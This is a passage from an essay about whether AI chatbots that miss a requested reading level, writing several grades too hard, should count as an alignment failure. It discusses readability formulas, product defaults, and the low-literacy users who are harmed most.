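Models can also often comply when something checks their work, as GPT-5 did in the TSAR competition, so the skill isn't entirely missing.

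The people most affected are also less able to complain. The OECD says that adults with low skills seldom take courses partly because they have limited awareness of their own skill gaps. An expert who dislikes the style of a reply can usually tell what is wrong and ask for something else, but a weak reader who struggles with a ninth-grade answer may assume that the subject is hard or that the fault is hers. If she does ask again in less fluent language, FABLE suggests that her answer will tend to be slightly worse.

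Missing a target grade on a readability formula doesn't necessarily make a text harder for the reader to understand. Overland's grade 9 text scored as easier than the grade 11 text, but patients understood it no better. A request for a school grade is also vague, because it doesn't specify a formula, whether the grade is a target or an upper limit, or whether the model may leave things out. The same text can meet the target on one formula and miss it by several grades on another, and it would be odd to call the model aligned or misaligned depending on which formula a researcher picked.

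A company that sets its chatbot to write at university level when users don't ask for a reading level has made a product choice, perhaps because many of its customers like detailed answers. Critics can reasonably call this a bad choice, since more than a third of American adults have low literacy or numeracy, but the chatbot has not failed to follow an instruction.

These objections show that a difficult default, or a miss of a grade or so, should not be treated as an alignment failure. They are much weaker against the largest misses, such as the passages that came out about ten grades too hard, because those texts are not what the user asked for under any readability formula or reasonable reading of the request.

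It is harder to say whether even these cases are failures of alignment or of ability. A model may lack the skill to judge the reading level of its own text, or it may have the skill but write in its usual style anyway because training gave it the wrong priorities. The rewriting loops don't settle this, because outside software judged the text. Developers could address a missing skill with a measuring tool or better training examples, but to correct wrong priorities they would need to change what they reward.

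The result is the same either way for the patient with strep throat. "Alignment gap" is a fair name for large, repeated failures to follow an explicit request, provided it doesn't suggest that the model has its own aim. The gap is modest compared with deception or sabotage, and it probably does the most harm to people who have few other ways to get an explanation they can read.
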